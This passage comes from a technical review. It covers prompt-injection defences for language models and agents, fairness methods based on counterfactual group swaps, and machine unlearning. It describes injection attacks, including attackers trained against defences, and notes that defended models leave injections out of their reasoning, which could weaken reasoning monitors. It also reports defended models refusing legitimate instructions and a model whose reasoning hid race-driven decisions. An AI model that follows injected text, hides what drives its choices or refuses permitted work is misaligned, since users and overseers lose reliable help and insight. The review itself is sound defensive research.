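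5. Update the trained model so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The score for token t is

Aₜ = ln p_frozen(yₜ | cue-free prompt, earlier tokens) − ln p_trained(yₜ | injected prompt, earlier tokens)

This score is the negative of the penalty in Han and colleagues' on-policy consistency training, so raising its average lowers the divergence between the two models.

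The advantage of scoring tokens is clearest when a response is partly good. In one test, a user asked for an explanation of biodiversity, and the document ended with an instruction to add a sentence saying that winter follows autumn. The model trained with Meta-SecAlign and the one trained with a reinforcement learning method both explained biodiversity correctly, then added the sentence. The SecOPD model gave only the explanation.

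The table shows how SecOPD might score such a mixed answer during training, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Trained model, with injection | Frozen model, without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ecosystem", in the explanation | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| "The", which opens the planted sentence | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| "season", the next word | 0.95 | 0.001 | −6.86 |
| "winter", which ends the sentence | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

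The penalty barely affects the explanation and falls almost entirely where the answer leaves the subject. The word "winter" gets almost no penalty, because the frozen model is also given the unfinished sentence and predicts the same ending. This does no harm, because a model that no longer starts the sentence will never reach that word.

If a response contains a good explanation along with the sentence the injection asked for, a judge that scores the whole response would mark it as a failure, and training would make both less likely. Over many samples this evens out, because similar explanations also appear in responses that the judge approves, but the signal is much noisier. Preference training has a different problem, which is that the model never trains on a mixed response, because one response in each pair answers only the request and the other follows only the injection.

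### Results against a trained attacker

Peng and colleagues compared an undefended version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with three versions fine-tuned using Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), respectively. During GRPO training, a judge model decided whether each whole response had followed the injection. The training data for all three methods was built from the same set of about 19,000 ordinary requests, none of which involved tool use.

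For the hardest test, Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each version. The attacker wrote ten injections for each of 1,024 test prompts, and an attack on a prompt counted as successful if any of the ten worked. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools. Here the attacks were fixed. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the average score on seven benchmarks without attacks.

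| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Trained attacker succeeds | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | Ability without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 74.0 | 88.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 79.8 | 88.1 |

Meta-SecAlign stopped most of the fixed attacks, but an attacker trained against it succeeded almost as often as against the undefended model. SecOPD reduced the trained attacker's success rate to 9.0% with no loss of average ability. GRPO was less secure against the trained attacker and lost 5 points of ability.

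SecOPD did less well on AgentDojo. It completed 90.7% of tasks without an attack but only 79.8% with one, while Meta-SecAlign fell only from 92.8% to 90.7%. The worst results were on the chat tasks, where SecOPD's completion rate dropped from 90.5% to 50.5% and a quarter of the attacks succeeded. An injection can evidently stop an agent from completing the user's task without getting it to do what the attacker wanted. The AgentDojo tests used a second defence, which repeats the user's request after tool outputs, so the low attack rates are not due to training alone.

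The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of scoring tokens. The GRPO judge checked only whether a response followed the injection, while SecOPD's frozen model also provided a detailed target for the user's task, so some of SecOPD's advantage may come from that cue-free target. The two training sets also contained different mixtures of attacks.

### Reasoning that does not mention the injection

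SecOPD also scores the model's reasoning tokens, so it discourages any mention of the cue, as Han and colleagues' method does. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model reasons as if there were no injection. This did not make its answers worse in their tests, but it could weaken monitors that look for signs of an attack in a model's reasoning.

Users may also want to know that someone tried to attack them. A cue-free target can't include such a warning, because the frozen model that writes it doesn't see the injection. A developer who wants warnings would need a separate detector or a different target.

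### Harmless instructions that go unanswered

A model can also learn to ignore too much. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and gave the prompts to versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions the models left unanswered.

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
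|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

The undefended models left at most 4% of questions unanswered, although the paper's appendix suggests that they received one question at a time. Li and colleagues call the missing answers refusals, but they counted every response from which they could not extract an answer, so the figures may include cut-off or badly formatted responses.

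The result for Llama 3 is partly what the defences are meant to produce. The prompt template in the appendix puts the second question in the field for untrusted data, where StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions. But the system prompt called for answers to both questions, so a model that followed it correctly would still have answered the second.

This explanation doesn't work for Mistral, because its template puts both questions in the same instruction. The training data may be the cause instead. StruQ and the original SecAlign always added the planted instruction after the ordinary data, so a model could fit those examples by ignoring instructions in the data field or by ignoring whichever instruction came last. The Mistral prompt also had no separate data field, and this unfamiliar format may have contributed.

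Meta-SecAlign randomly places the planted instruction before or after the data, which removes this shortcut. Gupta and colleagues found a similar benefit from varying the position of a user's suggestion.

Words that are common in attacks can also trigger false alarms. Li and colleagues gave models harmless prompts containing such words and asked whether each prompt was an injection. The defended models wrongly flagged at most 16% of these prompts. Four of the five separate filtering programs did much worse. One of the four flagged 14% of ordinary harmless prompts and 54% of those containing words common in attacks.

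### Guidance that an agent needs

In the exam test, the system prompt allowed the model to act on text in the data field. Agents often face this situation. If a user asks an agent to change a password, the website may e-mail a code with instructions to enter it. An agent that ignored every instruction in its tools' outputs would resist injections but could not finish the task.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure. In the password task, the undefended model found the code and completed the change. A defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, even though it had been told to finish the task without help. Of seven harmless tasks, Google's Gemma-4-12B left four unfinished with Meta-SecAlign and all seven with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the results don't indicate how common it is.

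Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the cause is a one-sided training signal. Each preference pair teaches the model not to follow an instruction in the data, and little in the training teaches it to act on useful guidance from the same place. They propose a condition that avoids this:

B_trained(context with injection) = B_frozen(context without injection)

Here B is the joint probability of whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it does what the attacker wants. If the condition holds, the trained agent completes tasks under attack as often as the original agent does when there is no attack. It does what the attacker wants only as often as the original would by accident. The condition lets the agent use tool outputs and requires only that the attacker's addition to them make no difference.

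Their method, RAISED, starts by having the frozen model create its own training data.

1. The model invents a small simulated environment, with a user request, three to six working tools and a program that checks for success.
2. In a separate run, the model attempts the task. Dhouib and colleagues keep the run only if it succeeds.
3. The model then plays the attacker. It sees a tool output and a malicious goal, but not the user's request, and writes an injection into that output.

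Many of the tasks require the model to follow guidance from a tool. For example, an error message may name the correct record to use, or a booking may turn out to need another confirmation. In some tasks the useful guidance resembles an injection, so the model can't rely on wording to tell them apart.

The trained model then learns to reproduce the frozen model's probabilities along each successful run. The loss for one run is

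Σ KL( qᵢ ‖ p_trained(· | hᵢ) )

The sum covers every token i that the frozen model wrote, and qᵢ is the frozen model's probability distribution for that token when there is no injection. The history hᵢ is everything before token i. Half of the training examples have injections in the tool outputs, and the other half have none.

This loss is stricter than the condition because it matches every token, not just the two outcomes. It also penalises a model that ignores useful guidance, since its next step would differ from the frozen model's. The examples without injections keep the model close to its original behaviour. Like BCT but unlike SecOPD, RAISED trains on text that the frozen model wrote.

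Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of longer tasks in which third-party content also contains legitimate instructions. They compared it with Meta-SecAlign, which they call SecAlign++. They trained their version of Meta-SecAlign less than the original recipe specifies, because longer training damaged other abilities. All figures are percentages.

| Model and defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attacks that succeed |
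|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, Meta-SecAlign | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron, none | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron, Meta-SecAlign | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |

On Gemma, RAISED and Meta-SecAlign both stopped nearly all the attacks, but RAISED preserved far more of the agent's usefulness. The difference was largest on AgentDyn, where Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion by 16 points even without an attack. A filter that deletes suspicious tool outputs only reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 16.1%. It also replaced the whole output, not just the injection, so the agent completed only 42.9% of tasks under attack, fewer than with no defence.

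The choice of training tasks mattered about as much as the loss. With existing tool-use data, Gemma completed 48.6% of AgentDyn tasks after DPO and 55.5% after training on the frozen model's probabilities. With RAISED's self-generated tasks, it completed 55.6% and 60.0%. Attack success was low in all four cases. Most of the benefit of the self-generated tasks disappeared when the researchers did not steer the model towards tasks that depend on a tool's guidance.

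Training may add less for models that already resist injections well. Fixed attacks on an undefended Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 5.8% of the time on AgentDojo, and RAISED reduced this to 0.9%. Putting markers around tool outputs and instructing the model not to follow instructions between them is a much simpler defence, and it also reduced the rate to 0.9%. The agent completed slightly more tasks under attack with this defence than with RAISED (85.4% compared with 84.1%). On Gemma, though, the same markers made attacks slightly more successful.

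All these tests used fixed attacks, so they provide only limited evidence about security. Meta-SecAlign also did well on AgentDojo in Peng and colleagues' experiments, yet the attacker trained against it succeeded 94% of the time. Dhouib and colleagues tried the same kind of trained attacker against their models, but in most cases its reward stayed at zero, so it had nothing to learn from. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attempt to train an attacker might succeed.

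### Injections in images, audio and video

An attacker can also paste text into an image or insert speech into a recording. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such cases. The trained model receives the file with the injection and writes an answer. A frozen model receives the same file with the injection blanked out, using a white patch in an image, silence in a recording or black frames in a video. At every token, training pulls the trained model's full set of probabilities towards those of the frozen model.

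Blanking preserves the layout of an image and the length of a recording. If the frozen model were given the shorter original recording, the trained model would also have to compensate for the difference in length. Hong and colleagues tested both versions on audio. Both stopped all the attacks, and the trained models answered about 60% of the users' questions correctly. However, training raised the error rate on ordinary speech recognition from 7.9% to 22.1% with the original recordings, and to 8.8% with the blanked ones. A placeholder therefore worked better than deletion for audio, though deletion often seems better for a whole sentence in a text prompt.

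The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that handles all three media. After training, it followed none of the injections in the test.

| Medium | Injections followed before training (%) | Correct answers, no attack, before training (%) | Correct answers under attack, before training (%) | Correct answers under attack, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 18.4 | 60.6 | 25.9 | 60.1 |
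| Image | 4.8 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| Video | 29.0 | 38.0 | 20.2 | 39.4 |

The untrained model followed only about 5% of the injections in images, so the fall to zero means little by itself. The improvement in its answers is more informative. Before training, image injections lowered the model's accuracy by 9 points, about twice the percentage of injections it followed, so they must also have interfered with answers when the model did not obey them.

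A defence can stop a model from following injections without removing this interference. ARGUS, an earlier method that adjusts a model's internal states as it runs, reduced the share of audio injections the model followed to 0.1%. But the model still answered only 33.1% of users' questions correctly under attack. Hong and colleagues measured the remaining influence by comparing each model's predictions with the injection present and with it blanked out. The average divergence on audio was 6.26 nats for the undefended model, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with their method.

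They also tested a version that, like SecOPD, scored only the tokens the model had written, without comparing the full sets of probabilities. It too stopped every attack, but accuracy under attack fell from 60.1% to 53.1% on audio and from 54.1% to 44.1% on images. SecOPD itself, which they ran separately, reached 58.5% on audio and 51.7% on images, so it is uncertain how much scoring only the written tokens reduces accuracy.

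The researchers put each injection in a separate block of the image or a separate stretch of the recording, so they knew where it was. If an attacker wrote the instruction across the part of a picture that the user asked about, blanking out the instruction would also remove the answer. Hong and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

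## Demographic cues: answering as if group membership were not stated

Group membership is harder to remove from a prompt than a planted instruction, which is a separate piece of text that a developer can cut out if they know where it is. A job applicant's name, college and way of writing may all indicate race, and some of them also matter for the decision. Deleting the word "Black" from a prompt therefore doesn't show how the model would have treated the same applicant if they had been white.

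### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The arrows in this diagram run from causes to effects:

```
group ────────────────────────────────────► prediction
group ────────► school, address, dialect ─► prediction
other causes ─► school, address, dialect ─► prediction
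```

Deleting the group from the input removes only the first path. The person's school, address and dialect keep their actual values and can still carry the group's influence. Counterfactual fairness also covers the second path, because it is defined by what those values would have been if the group had been different.

Let A be the group, X the person's other recorded features and U the unrecorded background causes. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all values x, a, a′ and y,

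P( Ŷ with A set to a is y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ with A set to a′ is y | X = x, A = a )

To calculate the right-hand side, one infers U from what is known about the person, changes A to a′, and recomputes everything that depends on A.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that uses the colour of a car to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. Suppose the preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and U = 2 has X = 3, but would have had X = 2 as a member of another race. An insurer that deletes race and uses X alone therefore overcharges this driver. To set a fair price, the insurer needs to know the driver's race so that it can calculate X − A = 2, which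 is the same in both cases.

Kusner and colleagues also predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 law students, assuming that race and sex affect entrance exam scores and earlier grades. When they deleted race and sex from the input, the predictions still depended on race through those scores. Their two fair models had slightly larger errors (0.918 and 0.929) than the model without race and sex (0.894) or the model that included them (0.873). The fair models are fair only if the assumed causes are right, and Kusner and colleagues say data generally can't confirm such assumptions.

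If the background causes have the same distribution in both groups, a counterfactually fair rule must also satisfy demographic parity, which means giving both groups positive decisions at the same rate. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two conditions are basically equivalent, because any rule that satisfies parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The conditions are not identical. A lender that approved the best half of one group and the worst half of the other would satisfy parity, but many applicants would have received a different decision as members of the other group.

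Research on language models usually tests something narrower, by changing only what the text says about a person's group.

### Swapping identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that detects toxic comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They define counterfactual token fairness as

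| f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ ε

for every comment x and every version x′ with one identity term swapped for another. Here f is the predicted probability and ε is the largest difference allowed.

Their main training method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty for such differences. The loss for one comment is

J(x) + λ · | g(x) − g(x′) |

J is the ordinary classification loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and g is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. Training can change both outputs, so neither is a fixed cue-free target. The human labels used in J keep the classifier from giving every comment the same score.

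The table shows the scores after training with this method and two alternatives. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, and augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data.

| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 7.78 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 3.61 |
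| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Neither sentence is toxic, so before training the first has a classification loss of −ln 0.02 = 3.91 and a penalty of 5 × 7.78 = 38.9. Logit pairing reduces the classification loss to 0.15 and the penalty to zero. The loss for the second sentence rises from 0.02 to 0.15, a much smaller change than the drop in the first. Blindness also closes the gap between the two sentences, but the classifier then labels both as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5.

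On short non-toxic comments, logit pairing cut the average gap in probability from 0.140 to 0.002 with almost no loss of overall performance. For identity terms that were not in the training list, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so the classifier had mostly learned to treat the listed words as interchangeable.

Some pairs should get different scores, since "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues say that training should exclude such pairs, and they tried to do this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such pairs. The gap on toxic comments still fell, from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the classifier's internal representations of the identity words much more alike, which affected every comment containing them. Leaving a pair out of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model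 will still treat its two versions differently.

### Why ordinary reward training can increase differences

Demir and colleagues extended this idea to chatbots, which write whole responses instead of giving a score. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning with a reward model, which scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so its training loss depends only on score differences within a prompt. It could add five points to the score of every response to prompts about women without changing that loss.

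GRPO, which Demir and colleagues used, also compares only responses to the same prompt. It samples several responses, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This cancels any bonus that applies equally to all responses to a prompt, but it doesn't compare the answers that a man and a woman receive to the same question.

GRPO does not cancel a bonus for tailoring the response to the group. Demir and colleagues looked for such a bonus by scoring identical responses under two versions of each prompt, one about a white person and one about a Black person. Responses sampled for the white version scored 0.331 higher under that version. Responses sampled for the Black version also scored higher under the white version, but only by 0.153. GRPO cancels the average advantage of 0.24, which leaves a bonus of about 0.09 for responses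 that match the group they were written for. For gender, this bonus was about 0.15. The person's group should have made no difference to the answer in any of these prompts.

### Linking the two versions of a prompt

Demir and colleagues tested four training methods that compare the two versions. The simplest, response matching, penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities under each version. This also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns, so the other three methods compare rewards.

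Reward symmetrisation scores each response twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other version, after fixed rules have swapped words such as "she" and "he". The model is trained on the average of the two scores. A response that scores well for only one group loses credit, but the method does not penalise unequal scores, so scores of 10 and 2, which average 6, beat two scores of 5.

Reward expectation matching penalises the gap between the average rewards μ and μ′ of the responses to the two versions:

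½ (μ − μ′)²

In practice, this becomes a correction to the reward of each response:

−α · (average for this version − average for the other) · (this reward − average for this version)

The average for this version excludes the response being scored. The experiments used α = 0.1. If the averages are 8 and 6, a response that scores 9 in the better-treated version loses 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. The method therefore works partly by discouraging the better answers to the favoured group, although the ordinary reward still encourages them.

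Its weakness is that μ and μ′ come from different prompts, and the reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The fourth method, transformed reward expectation matching, compares both sets of responses under the same prompt. Suppose the average rewards are as follows, after the rules have rewritten responses to fit the prompt where necessary.

| Scored under | Responses to the woman | Responses to the man |
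|---|---|---|
| The woman's prompt | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| The man's prompt | 6.8 | 7.5 |

Reward expectation matching compares 7.0 with 7.5, a gap of 0.5. The transformed version compares the numbers within each row, so its loss is ½ · 1.0² + ½ · 0.7² = 0.745. If the reward model added three points to every score under the man's prompt, the gap would grow to 3.5, but the transformed version's loss would not change.

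Like RMCT, these last two methods reduce a squared gap between averages and don't constrain the wording. They don't need a frozen model or a prompt without the cue. But equal rewards don't guarantee equal content, since a model could give men and women different career advice that the reward model scores equally.

### Results with Qwen3-4B

Demir and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people. The resulting model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender (female or male).

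The full dataset had 2,582 pairs. Following the researchers' written policy, an OpenAI model classified 1,737 pairs as needing the same answer, 379 as needing different answers, and 466 as acceptable either way, such as requests for advice before a blind date.

Three other language models judged whether each response would have given the same advice, used the same tone and assumed the same abilities for the other group, and whether it commented unnecessarily on the person's group. Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but lowered all four scores. The four new methods achieved similar rewards on prompts that did not mention people, and the judges gave transformed reward expectation matching the highest overall score.

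Response matching did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on open-ended responses. In one example, a user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model gave general advice when the user was white, but when the user was Black it suggested Black-led institutions and claimed that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster. Yet the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts was only about 0.005. Small differences at each token can add up over a long answer, so a low token-level loss is weak evidence that a model treats two people alike. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. On BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test, ordinary GRPO didn't appear to increase bias.

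None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was at the start. The judges' scores are also noisy. Each judge saw one response at a time and had to imagine the swap, and agreement between judges was only 0.26 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In another experiment, the training data included pairs that called for different answers, but the new methods applied only to pairs that called for the same answer. The judged quality of written advice that should depend on the group stayed close to its starting level, whereas it fell with ordinary GRPO. But the transformed method scored below ordinary GRPO on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, and gaps in yes-or-no decisions about people were as large as with ordinary GRPO. The model had learned some selectivity in its advice, but this did not carry over to every kind of question.

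### Group membership that the prompt does not state

Removing names from applications doesn't always hide race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Models recommended more interviews for applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, than for those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white.

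The college may also signal prestige or region. But the difference shrank when Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations to neutralise race, using examples from an unrelated dataset. This suggests the models were responding at least partly to race.

They also found that simple tests can miss a bias. With short prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open models. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, the gap rose to 11 points in one of these models, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

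This is a problem for training as well as testing. If a developer built training pairs from the simple prompts, the model's answers would nearly match from the start, so there would be little to correct and the bias could still appear in realistic use.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared anywhere in its reasoning.

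Dialect is even harder to remove because it can affect every sentence. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and more often suggested convicting them of crimes, although the text did not state anyone's race. To remove the cue, a developer would have to rewrite the user's words, which could change their meaning or tone.

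Developers may not know which groups their users belong to. Wang, Yin and colleagues note in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that privacy laws, including the EU's GDPR, restrict the collection of data on ethnic origin. Developers can infer group membership from proxies such as location, but a weak proxy can make them over- or underestimate a bias.

### Editing activations instead of training

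Karvonen and Marks' edit works while the model is running. For each layer, they found a direction u along which activations differed between the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups' averages. They then changed each activation vector v to

v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the averages were 3 for one group and −1 for the other, every activation would move to 1 along that direction and stay the same in all others. Unlike ACT, this requires no cue-free prompt for each input.

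The edit kept differences in interview rates below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. MMLU accuracy fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3.

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested a similar method on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. For each record, the researchers compared the model's activations with those on a counterfactual version with the person's race changed, then added the difference to the activations as a "steering vector".

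They made the counterfactual records in two ways. In the first, they changed only the race entry. In the second, they also asked a language model to change any other features it predicted race would affect. The table shows how steering changed the average effect of race on the predicted probability, and how it changed accuracy in percentage points.

| Source of the steering vector | Race effect, UTIs | Accuracy, UTIs | Race effect, reoffending | Accuracy, reoffending |
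|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTIs, race entry only | −0.154 | −5.5 | −0.089 | −4.3 |
| Reoffending, race entry only | −0.125 | −1.0 | +0.165 | −2.5 |
| UTIs, language model | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −2.0 |
| Reoffending, language model | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.6 |

Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight cases, and vectors from one task often worked on the other. Changing only the race entry usually reduced the effect more but also lowered accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this change may create unrealistic records, so that the vector captures how unrealistic they are as well as race.

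The reductions came mainly from the direct effect of race. The indirect effect, measured through the activations of one layer, stayed the same or rose slightly in several cases. The evidence for choosing that layer was weak, since switching it off removed only 1.6% of the effect of race.

### When the right answer depends on the group

So far, the target has been identical treatment. A developer can test for it by swapping a word, and nobody has to decide which group differences are legitimate. Much of anti-discrimination law starts from the same principle.

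Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, object that ignoring group membership treats every distinction between groups as unfair. They found that a model could ignore group differences and still get a perfect score on 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks. But US law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In medicine, models that ignore group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities.

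Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the model should distinguish between two groups, and in the other half it should treat them the same. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions in the first half and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 in the second. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 60%. Its contextual awareness is the share of those 800 picks that are correct, or 600/(600 + 200) = 75%.

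Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had nearly perfect scores on older fairness tests but rarely exceeded 75% on either measure. Prompts that told models to be unbiased usually lowered difference awareness further. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

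Four of the eight sets depend on contestable values, such as whether an insult does more harm to a group that already faces the stereotype. The benchmark also leaves out medical cases. In Demir and colleagues' data, 87 of 1,144 pairs of health prompts called for different answers and another 176 allowed them. Training a model to answer every pair identically would therefore be wrong for about one pair in 13.

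Models may recognise more differences than their answers show. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters. Asking them to identify relevant differences before deciding improved the results of ten models on four benchmarks. If this explanation is right, training only on pairs with identical answers could strengthen the shortcut.

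What a model learns about one attribute may not apply to others. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) criticises research on fair machine learning for treating different kinds of discrimination as interchangeable. The experiments by Demir and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks cover only Black and white people, and men and women.

### Can race or sex change while everything else stays fixed?

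A deeper objection is that the counterfactual may make no sense. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. A standard causal diagram treats sex as a trait that affects admission directly and through the choice of department. Researchers can then change an applicant's sex on paper while keeping the department fixed, and call the remaining effect discrimination.

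This assumes modularity, the assumption that one can change each causal link without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category doesn't work this way. Many of its supposed effects, which might include the subjects people expect women to study, are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. Removing them all leaves a physical feature without the social meaning that makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They conclude that researchers should first describe what makes up a group and then debate what fairness to it requires. Kohler-Hausmann had raised similar concerns about race in a 2019 law article.

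Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. An experiment that randomises the names on job applications changes one of these, the race an employer perceives. Garg and colleagues give the narrower defence that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity.

These replies show that a swap can be a well-defined edit, but not that the edit isolates race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that most interpretations of experiments with swapped names make the same mistake, since a name also suggests other things about a person. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that anyone using counterfactual fairness must first decide which alternative worlds count as close to the real one.

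A developer who builds training pairs has to make the same choice. Suppose a résumé describes a Black graduate of Howard. If the other version describes a white graduate of Howard, the model learns to ignore the stated race but can still treat the college as a sign of race. If the other version describes a white graduate of Georgetown, the model also learns to ignore the college, even when it is evidence of the applicant's training.

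## Unlearning: answering as if the training data had never been seen

Training data influences a model through its weights, so a developer cannot remove that influence by deleting text from the prompt, as they could with a user's opinion. A frozen copy of the model has the same weights, so it cannot supply the training target. The target could instead come from a model retrained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten.

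Developers may need to remove the effect of certain training data when someone asks a company to delete their personal data, when a data licence expires, or when a model has learned something dangerous. Retraining the model without that data is usually too expensive. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain. Machine unlearning tries to get a similar result by changing the existing model.

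### The retrained model as the target

If the retrained model were available, the loss could take the same form as for a cue:

E[ KL( p_retrained(· | x) ‖ p_trained(· | x) ) ]

Here both models read the same prompt x. Only their training data differ.

The formal definition compares weights instead of answers. Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. In a version from 2021 that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) discuss in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, an unlearning procedure must satisfy

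Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

for every set R of possible weights, and also the same inequality with the two models exchanged. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, for example, a property that 10% of retrained models have must appear in between 9.0% and 11.1% of unlearned ones.

An unlearned model should answer as if it had never seen the deleted data, so it may still answer correctly on that data. Suppose a training set contains a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can memorise that label, but a model that never saw the picture would call it a cat, so deleting the example should change the answer. If the picture shows an ordinary cat and is correctly labelled, a model retrained without it will probably still give the right answer because it has learned from other cats, and the unlearned model should too.

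### Replacing distinctive names

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced the unlearning method closest to cue removal. The goal was to make Llama 2 7B answer as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books.

An obvious approach is to train on the books with the loss reversed, so that correct predictions become less likely. But most words in a novel can be predicted from a general knowledge of English. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the reversed loss mainly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". It also doesn't train the model toward a better answer. When the model predicts that Harry's best friend is Ron, lowering the probability of "Ron" may only make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

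Eldan and Russinovich therefore estimated what a model not trained on the books would predict at each token, which they call the generic prediction. Their procedure has four steps.

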